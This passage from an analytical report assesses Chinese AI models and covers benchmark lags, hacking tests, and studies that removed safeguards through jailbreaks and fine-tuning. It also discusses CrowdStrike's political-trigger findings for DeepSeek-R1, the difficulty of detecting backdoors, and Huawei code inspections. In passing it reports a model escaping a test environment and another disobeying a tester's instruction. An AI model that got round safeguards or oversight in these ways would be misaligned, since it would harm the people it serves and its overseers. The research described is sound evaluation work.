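| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
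| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32%, estimated | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |

V4 had almost caught up in science and mathematics but was far behind in hacking. An assessor worried about cyberattacks should therefore use the hacking score instead of the average.

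Two of V4's worst results came from tests that outsiders cannot see, and DeepSeek's defenders can object to that. CAISI uses such tests because a developer may have trained on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which inflates the score. Separate tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 give that worry some support. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular found the model repeatedly reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. The gap also appears on the public hacking puzzles, though CAISI estimated V4's score there from a sample of the tasks.

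Another objection is that the testers may have set up the model badly, which can make an open-weight model look weak. CAISI checked for this by repeating the GPQA test, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek had published. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave every model the same agent software and budget. These checks are good evidence against a gross error, but they are less reassuring about the results of the long agent tasks, where a model may do better with software designed for it. UK AISI acknowledges that its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

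CAISI also said that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it didn't pick out V4's worst scores from a larger, unpublished set. Readers have to trust CAISI on this, because the list has changed between reports. The results it published for another Chinese model in July omit ARC-AGI-2 and include a new hacking test. There is no sign that the change was meant to hurt the Chinese side, since ARC-AGI-2 had been one of V4's weakest benchmarks.

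The cost comparison favored DeepSeek this time. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out two other benchmarks for technical reasons. An official who wanted to protect American firms would have had a strong reason to leave out this result, because low prices win customers. CAISI included it among the key findings, which is some evidence that the testers reported what they found.

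### The 2026 hacking tests

In July 2026, the British and American agencies UK AISI and CAISI turned to testing how well Chinese models could carry out cyberattacks. Their joint test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that asks models to turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, Zhipu's model from June, scored 24%. The leading American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

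K3 did better on the simulated company network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best publicly released closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had left open on purpose. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone.

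CAISI's own report that month gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, not 24%, so a gap of two or three points may come from the test set-up. K3's 44-point deficit against the American models is far too large to explain that way. Irregular's private tests also support this conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the firm's harder set of tasks. Shen presented the government result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI, while Lutnick presented it as proof of American leadership.

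GLM-5.2 produced the most favourable security results CAISI has published for a Chinese model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on every model. They picked the most effective attack on each model using one set of scenarios, then measured it on a separate set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The testers also used a prompt that Zhipu recommended for mathematics, without which the model's scores would have been 5–10% lower. Given the hijacking results, it is no longer fair to apply the 2025 hijacking figure to Chinese models in general.

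GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious framing. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than other Chinese ones.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was much stronger. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. Other estimates differ by a few months, as they do for earlier models:

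| Model | Assessor | What the assessor measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Average of five domains | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
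| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the last row from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. If CAISI were skewing its numbers to make American firms look good, its lags should be longer than everyone else's, or shorter if it were trying to cause alarm. Its hacking lag for GLM-5.2 matches the British figure on short tasks, and its lag for GLM-5.3 is shorter than Epoch's. Its eight-month lag for V4 covers all subjects, so it isn't directly comparable with the British five months. The figures show no consistent bias in either direction, though eight rows are too few to rule one out.

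Several parties with conflicting interests agree that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. Zhipu itself reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

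The most alarming comparison came from Anthropic's test, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's article on the controversy, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too risky to release widely. The difference of six could easily be chance. Anthropic had a commercial reason to alarm people about a competitor, and Zhipu had one to boast, so their agreement that the model is strong is more convincing than either company's word alone.

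### How outside testers broke the safeguards

An earlier test had also found DeepSeek's refusals weak. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and the model blocked none of them. Other leading models blocked at least some. CAISI's 94% result, obtained eight months later on a different model in the same family, supports the earlier finding.

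FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested whether American models would hold up under a stronger attack. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) used this option to train refusals out of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They also trained refusals out of a smaller open-weight model derived from R1. Before the extra training, all four models refused almost every harmful request and scored at most 6% on a 0–100% scale of harmfulness. Afterwards, all four scored over 80%. Moderation systems on the American companies' training services did not prevent this.

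These results show that Chinese models are not the only ones with removable safeguards, but they don't show that the models are equally safe. Murphy and colleagues also tried ordinary jailbreak prompts, which need no extra training, and found R1 somewhat less robust than the other models. They noted that a simple filter on the American models' answers would have stopped their attack. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could add one quickly, but nobody can add a filter to a copy of R1 that a criminal has already downloaded.

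Murphy and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about all such percentages. Some jailbreaks succeeded only by turning a harmful question into a harmless one, which the automated scorer still marked as harmful. One version of their attack scored over 93% but left the model unable to reason properly. A model can therefore comply with a request without giving much help. In tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in the answers. The 94% for R1-0528 is a share of responses and does not measure harm.

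The objection to CAISI's downloaded copies does not apply to FAR.AI's later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used DeepSeek's official service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every harmful request when asked directly. Under three kinds of attack, it complied 98–100% of the time and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The easiest attack took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak posted online for V3.2.

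### What openness explains and what the maker explains

Much of what these tests found would be true of any capable open-weight model from any country. Users can remove its refusals. AISI notes that a developer who has released the weights can no longer monitor users, ban them, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model.

Openness also reduces some of the risks that governments see in Chinese companies. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits, because no data returns to the provider and the provider cannot change or switch off the model. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers is less exposed to Beijing's access to Zhipu than one that sends patient records to Zhipu's service.

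A few findings are evidence about the developers themselves. DeepSeek controls the service on which FAR.AI ran its tests, and it could have blocked a jailbreak that was already public. Its failure to do so is evidence of carelessness, or at least of other priorities, and the openness of its models does not excuse it. Companies also choose how much effort to put into making their models resist hijacking, and the difference between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 suggests that Chinese companies vary considerably.

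Zhipu also deserves some credit for caution. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. The article also lists Zhipu's protections, which are screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the training remains in place when someone downloads the model.

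That training did not hold up well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is accurate, but it sets an open-weight model against a closed one, so it cannot show how much of the difference is Zhipu's fault. The weak result is compatible with the delay, since a company can take a risk seriously and still release a model that nobody could have secured in two weeks.

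### Can any result count in the developer's favour?

In 2025 Lutnick cited DeepSeek's poor results as a reason that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In 2026 the worry was that Chinese models had become good at hacking. A Chinese developer might reasonably ask what score would have satisfied Washington. If weak and strong results are both treated as signs of danger, the scores are not evidence of whether the developer is dangerous, for the same reason that Earl Warren's argument about sabotage failed.

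The best reply is that weak safeguards and strong capability are different risks, and that they fall on different people.

| Result | For a company using the model | For the public, if criminals use it |
|---|---|---|
| Good at hacking | Helps it find its own flaws | More dangerous |
| Poor at hacking | Less useful | Less dangerous |
| Agents easy to hijack | More dangerous | Little direct effect |
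| Refuses harmful requests under attack | Little effect | Safer, until someone removes the refusals |

On this view, the results could have helped the developers, and some did. V3.1's poor hacking scores in 2025 were reassuring for the public, and CAISI also reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which was good news for its users. CAISI's published findings therefore pass the test better than the commerce secretary's statements about them.

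Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so only weak hacking ability would be strong evidence that it poses little risk of misuse, and any developer who tries to build a model that programs well will tend to produce one that hacks well too. Judging models this way isn't prejudice if the assessor treats gpt-oss and other American open-weight models the same. But CAISI's reports on V4, K3 and GLM-5.2 contain no score above which a model would be too dangerous to release, so officials can decide after seeing the result whether it was too high or too low.

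A lag in months is a poor substitute for such a threshold. It is useful to AISI, which treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before criminals get similar tools without the safeguards. But a model eight months behind a fast-moving frontier may still be able to hack a hospital, and the lag would grow if American companies sped up, even if the Chinese model stayed the same. CNAS is right to argue that governments should judge what Chinese systems can do and not only how far behind they are. An absolute standard would have to cover American systems too.

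Blanco reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is mild evidence in the model's favour. Attackers seldom reveal their tools and a month is a short time, but people who expected a quick surge of attacks should now expect a somewhat smaller one.

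The Commerce Department also cited a reported jailbreak technique as one reason for forcing Anthropic, an American company, to switch off Fable 5, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. This weakens the charge that US officials worry about jailbreaks only in Chinese models.

None of these tests measured intent. As the worked example showed, a high jailbreak rate barely changes the odds between a careless developer and a hostile one. FAR.AI's results support this, since the American companies whose safeguards it removed had no wish to help terrorists, and their models still complied. High hacking scores are equally weak evidence of intent, because American companies also pursue and advertise them. A model that behaved worse only for particular users, or only when a certain word appeared, would be much harder to explain as neglect, and testers have to look for that separately.

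## Searching for concealed harm: Huawei's code and DeepSeek's trigger words

An inspector who suspects that a product hides something can read its code or test how it responds to suspicious inputs. Britain spent a decade reading the code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. An American security company later tested DeepSeek-R1 with thousands of programming tasks, many of which mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Both searches found flaws but no proof that anyone had planted them.

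### Britain's inspection centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and agreed its annual budget with Huawei, so the company under suspicion paid its own inspectors. The government tried to make up for this by requiring inspectors to hold the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also led the appointment of senior managers. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

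From 2014, an Oversight Board judged the centre's work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government and the telecoms industry. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes a yearly government-funded audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The auditors, Ernst & Young, found only minor faults, such as four hardware deliveries that took longer than the agreed 12 weeks.

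The audit looked for pressure from Huawei but not from the government, so it could not have caught a minister pressing the centre for a bad verdict. Other arrangements made such pressure harder to apply. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the network operators and Huawei at the same time, except in rare cases when a flaw was so serious that Huawei got the details later. The Board also agreed its reports unanimously, so Huawei's executive accepted some very unflattering findings, though he or she would have known that GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Protectionism was an unlikely motive, because Britain had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect.

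### Matching the code to the equipment

The inspectors read source code, the instructions that programmers write. Network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei built its products in China from different source code than it sent to Banbury, a clean inspection would show nothing about the software in British networks. HCSEC therefore tried to establish what it called binary equivalence by building a product from the source code it held and checking that the result was equivalent to the software Huawei had released.

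They ran into trouble at once because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. By the end of 2017 Huawei had resent every package, and each contained more code than before. The Board treated the omissions as a fault in how Huawei managed its code. They look suspicious, but a company with chaotic records would also leave files out.

Huawei also couldn't reliably build the same product twice. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* attributes this partly to the virtual machines Huawei used to build its software, which still held leftovers from earlier builds. Many of the tools were also long out of support, and some could produce different output from the same input. In 2018 the centre had a matching build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it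 depended on other software their networks lacked. The NCSC advised that nobody could be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code running in British networks.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. Each took a special effort, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep it up. Even a perfect match shows only that the inspectors read the right code, not that the code is any good.

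### What the inspectors found

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covers 2014–15, concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The Board offered only "limited assurance" in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

In 2019, for example, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. An attacker wouldn't need Huawei's help to exploit these flaws.

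One finding did look like concealment. Huawei required its programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. The inspectors found code that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, which made the program appear to follow the rules. In the finished binary for a circuit board that handles data from untrusted sources, they also found that about 11% of direct calls to memory-copying functions went to unsafe versions. The Board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. That is dishonest, but the people most likely to be fooled were Huawei's own quality checkers. Someone hiding a spying tool from British inspectors would be unlikely to leave the disguise in source code that the inspectors were going to read.

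The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they were "a result of Chinese state interference". Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted that line. The judgment deserves some weight, because the NCSC had always classed Huawei as high-risk and had no reason to go easy on it. It does not mean that the equipment was safe, since an attacker who knew about the flaws and could reach the equipment might have shut down a network. The judgment also leaves open whether the Chinese state had found some of the same flaws and kept quiet about them.

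The reports also do not show how Huawei compared with its competitors. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, said that the centre existed because "we treat them differently to other vendors", according to Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). The Board measured Huawei against good industry practice but did not put Ericsson or Nokia through the same inspection, and about 40 specialists reading any large company's code would find many flaws.

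The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records a significant rise in the number of flaws that the centre found in 2019. The NCSC attributed this to better inspection and a few badly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's work, though an official who wanted to alarm people could have presented the same rise as a worsening trend.

### Why Britain changed its mind in 2020

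On 28 January 2020, the NCSC published its advice on high-risk suppliers (NCSC, 2020). The government kept them out of the core of the 5G network, where the most sensitive functions are, and capped their share of the rest at 35%. The cap was mainly meant to prevent dependence. According to the Express & Star, the NCSC thought Britain might otherwise become "nationally dependent" on Huawei within three years.

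On 14 July the UK government went much further, announcing in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

The main change was in American law. On 15 May the United States amended its export rules to bar anyone without a licence from supplying Huawei with chips that it had designed and that a factory had made using American technology. NCSC analysts identified two consequences that directly affected their plan for managing the security risk to Britain, which the expected shortages did not. First, HCSEC was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on a US trade blacklist, so Huawei could no longer send it the affected products or their designs. Second, if Huawei managed to keep supplying equipment, it would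 have to redesign it around other companies' processors or make chips without American tools. The analysts called making chips without American tools a "truly Herculean task". Inspectors would have to examine products built in a hurry with untested tools, and might never gain confidence in them.

So no new finding about Huawei's code or about Beijing prompted the ban. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no input into the 2020 decisions. In its report that September, the board reached the same verdict as the year before and added that this did not suggest British networks were any more vulnerable. But the NCSC cited Huawei's history of poor software engineering as a reason to doubt that it could redesign its products safely. A better-run company facing the same sanctions might have received a milder response.

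Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, wrote instead that the government had given in to pressure from the United States and from many Conservative members of Parliament. Both explanations can be true. The NCSC's analysis gives a good reason to stop buying new equipment, whatever ministers wanted, but a weaker reason to remove equipment already installed. The American rule did not affect maintenance of existing equipment, though the NCSC feared that a later one might, and Huawei said it had stockpiled spare parts. The political explanation therefore better explains the 2027 removal deadline than the ban on purchases.

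The government also went further than its experts when it announced that the sanctions made it "impossible to continue to guarantee the security" of Huawei's equipment. The NCSC had written that gaining confidence would be extremely hard and might be impossible, and since 2018 the Oversight Board had offered only limited assurance, well short of a guarantee.

US restrictions meant to cut Huawei off from advanced chips created much of the risk that Britain then acted on. That doesn't make the NCSC's analysis wrong, because a product that inspectors cannot examine is riskier whoever stopped the inspection. But people who cite the British ban as evidence of a Chinese backdoor are mistaken. Britain would have had the same reason to act whether or not Huawei had hidden anything, so the ban's likelihood ratio is about 1.

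### DeepSeek's trigger words

Researchers can't read an AI model's weights as an engineer reads source code, so they usually have to look for hidden behaviour by trying inputs. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a search that used 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The company's researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 each task with 121 versions of its standing instructions. One version told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and others mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. None of these details was relevant to the task.

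The researchers ran every combination five times, which gave 250 responses per version and 30,250 in all. Another AI model scored each piece of code for security. This AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a CrowdStrike employee scored by hand.

Without the added details, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike summarised this as an increase of "up to 50%".

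That is a relative change, and the exact figure is 43% (27.2 / 19 = 1.43). The absolute change is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred. Someone who sees only "50%" could easily think that half of R1's code for Tibetan customers is dangerous. As with CAISI's hijacking ratio, a company needs the underlying rates. About one program in five was flawed even without the trigger words, so the company should check all of R1's code for every customer.

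### The problem of many comparisons

The 8.2-point gap could also be partly luck. If the 19% is also based on 250 responses and the added words had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. But the researchers compared 120 versions with the plain one, so even a model with no political bias would probably produce three or four such gaps, with worse code in about half of them.

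A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Here it would require a gap that chance produces only 0.04% of the time, and the Tibet result falls well short of that. The calculation is rough, because five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other and all the versions share one baseline. CrowdStrike reported that several versions differed significantly from the baseline, but did not describe a correction for the number of versions it had tried.

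Luck is a poor explanation for the whole result. The researchers had expected trouble with subjects that Beijing dislikes, and they found it there, including with Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. If the bad results were due to chance, they would also have appeared among the American drug companies and European carmakers on the list. The researchers also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

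CrowdStrike's data could provide a much better test. The prompts combined twelve settings with nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each, and thirteen named organisations brought the total to 121 versions. Tibet therefore appears in twelve versions, with 3,000 responses between them. If the word itself makes R1's code worse, those responses taken together should be worse than the 3,000 for customers in the United States. This comparison would also account for differences between settings. Writing for an industrial control system may be harder than writing for nobody in particular, so some of the 8.2 points may have nothing to do with Tibet. CrowdStrike gave a flaw rate for only one of the twelve Tibet versions. Other researchers could repeat the experiment, ideally after announcing which comparison they will use as the test.

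### A planted function or a side effect

If the effect is real, DeepSeek may have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, or the effect may be an unintended result of censorship. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a company that trains a model to treat Falun Gong as bad might teach it to behave badly whenever the name comes up. CrowdStrike favoured the second explanation but said it lacked the information to be sure. It compared the effect to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, including Chinese ones, so its preference for the less sinister explanation is more convincing than a preference for the sabotage explanation would have been.

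The details of the experiment also fit an accident better than sabotage.

| What CrowdStrike observed | If DeepSeek planted a function | If censorship training spilled over |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code rises from 19% to 27.2% | Surprising, since a planted trigger would normally work almost every time | Expected |
| R1 refuses 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong | Surprising, since a refusal warns the target | Expected |
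| Some of the flawed code isn't even valid code | Surprising, since the customer would notice | Expected |
| A model trained on R1's answers shows the same bias | Possible | Expected |

A saboteur might choose a small increase in flaws because it would be hard to notice. But he would have to find out which programs were flawed and how, and the refusals would alert people to the sabotage.

CrowdStrike called the refusals an "intrinsic kill switch". R1 would often plan the task in detail, noting that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, and then decline to help. The researchers ran the raw model with no outside filter, so the refusal must come from its training. "Refusal" is a plainer name than "kill switch", which suggests that someone in China could turn the model off. Nothing in the experiment supports that.

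A third possibility is that R1 writes worse code for any disreputable customer. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State in its list, which is a good control for this, but did not publish the result. If R1 wrote equally bad code for the Islamic State, the cause would have less to do with the Communist Party. CrowdStrike also ran the same prompts on Western models, which almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. That comparison is fair for Falun Gong, but most of the politically sensitive words were ones that trouble Beijing. An equal test of an American model would also use subjects that its own maker or government finds awkward, and CrowdStrike acknowledged that other models might have their own triggers.

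### The same model on two hosts

Two researchers at the University of Waterloo tried something closer to that equal test. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States, and 50 on subjects awkward for Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. They did not try to decide which answers were correct. Instead they measured how far each model's answers were from everyone else's. A separate AI model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers had similar numbers. The score for model M, with K models and N questions, was

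D(M) = average over the N questions of [average distance from M's answer to the answers of the other K − 1 models]

They also had two AI judges rate how evasive or slanted each answer was.

| Model and where it ran | Subject | Its score | Average of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on DeepSeek's own website | China | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| R1 hosted by Amazon | China | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| R1 on DeepSeek's own website | United States | 0.030 | 0.028 |
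| Meta's chatbot, based on Llama 4 | Meta | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, hosted by Amazon | Meta | 0.030 | 0.034 |

An auditor would correctly report a strong bias on China after testing R1 on DeepSeek's website, and none after testing Amazon's copy. Meta, an American company, shows the same pattern. Its own chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, but the downloadable model behind it did not. A regulator who calls DeepSeek's behaviour proof of political control has to explain what Meta's behaviour proves, though a company protecting its reputation differs from a government protecting its version of history.

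These results do not show that R1 is free of censorship when run outside DeepSeek's servers. CrowdStrike found refusals in the raw model. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked for political opinions and facts, not code, and looked only for answers that stood out from the group.

The results also depend on the comparison models. Most of them were Western, and the researchers warned that Eastern ones might have produced different results. R1 might look normal next to five other Chinese models, and a bias that all the Western models shared would not show up. The distance measure also raised some false alarms. It flagged Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an outlier on American politics, but neither AI judge found Claude evasive. Someone who wanted to accuse Anthropic of political bias could have stopped after the distance measure.

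Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of pairs of models to find patterns that only one of them had, and their results were similarly balanced. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a pattern linked to the Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully. In Meta's Llama they found a pattern for American exceptionalism, which worked in much the same way when strengthened.

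Bricken works for Anthropic, which competes with both companies, but the method exposed patterns in an American model as well as a Chinese one. The researchers found another Communist Party pattern in a small DeepSeek model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek may therefore have inherited the pattern from Alibaba. The researchers made no claim about whether anyone had trained these patterns in deliberately.

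### What a failed search is worth

In the worked example, inspectors had a 50% chance of finding a planted function, so a clean search roughly halved the assessor's probability that one existed. Other detection rates give very different results. This table starts from a 10% probability and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

| Chance that the search would catch a planted function | Belief after a clean search |
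|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 10% |

A clean search almost settles the matter in the first row and leaves her view unchanged in the last, but "we searched and found nothing" doesn't show which row applies. A laboratory that reports a clean search should therefore also report its catch rate, which it can measure by hiding something and seeing whether the searchers find it.

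Arbabi and Kerschbaum did this with a small American model. They trained it on sets of answers in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from DeepSeek's website, and their score rose with that share. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their method on artificial data whose patterns they all knew in advance. It found more of the patterns unique to one model than earlier methods did, but it also raised more false alarms. It was less dependable on real models, where it found the main Communist Party pattern in all five training runs but the American one in only four. An auditor who ran it once could therefore have missed the American pattern in Llama by chance.

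These tests measured how well the methods detect a broad slant that affects many answers. A backdoor triggered by one secret phrase is far harder to find. If the phrase were four words in a fixed order from a list of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have a one in ten billion chance of finding the right one. A clean result from any amount of ordinary testing for such a backdoor belongs in the bottom row of the table.

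Comparing a model's internal activity with that of a trusted earlier version may work better. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite earlier work that used such comparisons to study "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour. But a foreign developer suspected of planting a backdoor is unlikely to supply a clean copy.

The inspectors of Huawei's code were good at finding ordinary bugs, having found hundreds, so their failure to find any obvious spying tool is some evidence that the code they read contained none. That evidence applied to British networks only as far as the inspected code matched the code on the equipment. Until 2019 almost none of it matched, so a clean inspection was little evidence about what operators were running.

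If a search cannot find the danger, the assessor should give its result little weight either way. She should rely on her prior, including who could have planted a hidden function and what they would gain, and on measures that work whether or not one exists. British operators limited which parts of their networks an outsider could reach, which made any flaw, planted or not, harder to exploit. A company can limit the harm from an AI model in a similar way by running it without internet access or by having someone else check the code it writes. The same reasoning applies to American models with secret weights, in which outsiders have even less chance of finding a backdoor.

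### Telling carelessness from sabotage

A deliberate flaw can be identical to an ordinary bug, and a sensible saboteur would make sure it was. An inspector therefore has to look at the pattern of flaws across the product. Careless engineers make mistakes everywhere, including in places no spy would care about. Huawei's 304 partial copies of an encryption library fit this pattern, since they made its own software harder to maintain. A saboteur would want a few flaws in useful places, ideally ones only the saboteur could exploit. The NCSC noted that a range of attackers could have used Huawei's flaws, so a Chinese agency that planted them would also have opened British networks to its competitors.

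A company's response to a warning also helps distinguish sabotage from incompetence. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, Huawei fixed them but introduced another major flaw in the process. If the new flaw had given the same access as the old ones, and this had happened repeatedly, sabotage would have become a serious possibility. A new, unrelated flaw suggests poor engineering instead.

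The best evidence would be a record of who wrote the flawed code, when, and on whose instructions. The NCSC expected suppliers to be able to trace every binary back to its code and its programmers, but Huawei had been too careless with its records for that. As a result, evidence that could have cleared it of sabotage or proved its guilt was missing. For an AI model, the equivalent record would cover the training data and the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers. CrowdStrike had no such record for R1, so it could offer only a plausible explanation. A regulator could require these records from every developer, domestic or foreign, before anyone is accused.

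## Reports of misconduct and incidents

A laboratory can test a model at any time, but a regulator learns of misconduct or an accident only if somebody notices and reports it. The source may be a competitor, a security company with a product to sell, or a government in a trade dispute, and often nobody else has the records. During 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of secretly training models on the outputs of American ones. Moonshot's K3 left a test environment weeks after American models had done the same, and a hacker used Chinese AI models against South Korean banks.

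### Anthropic's accusation

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, its AI model, in China. On 23 February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting access through resellers and using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

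| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic said ties them to the company |
|---|---|---|
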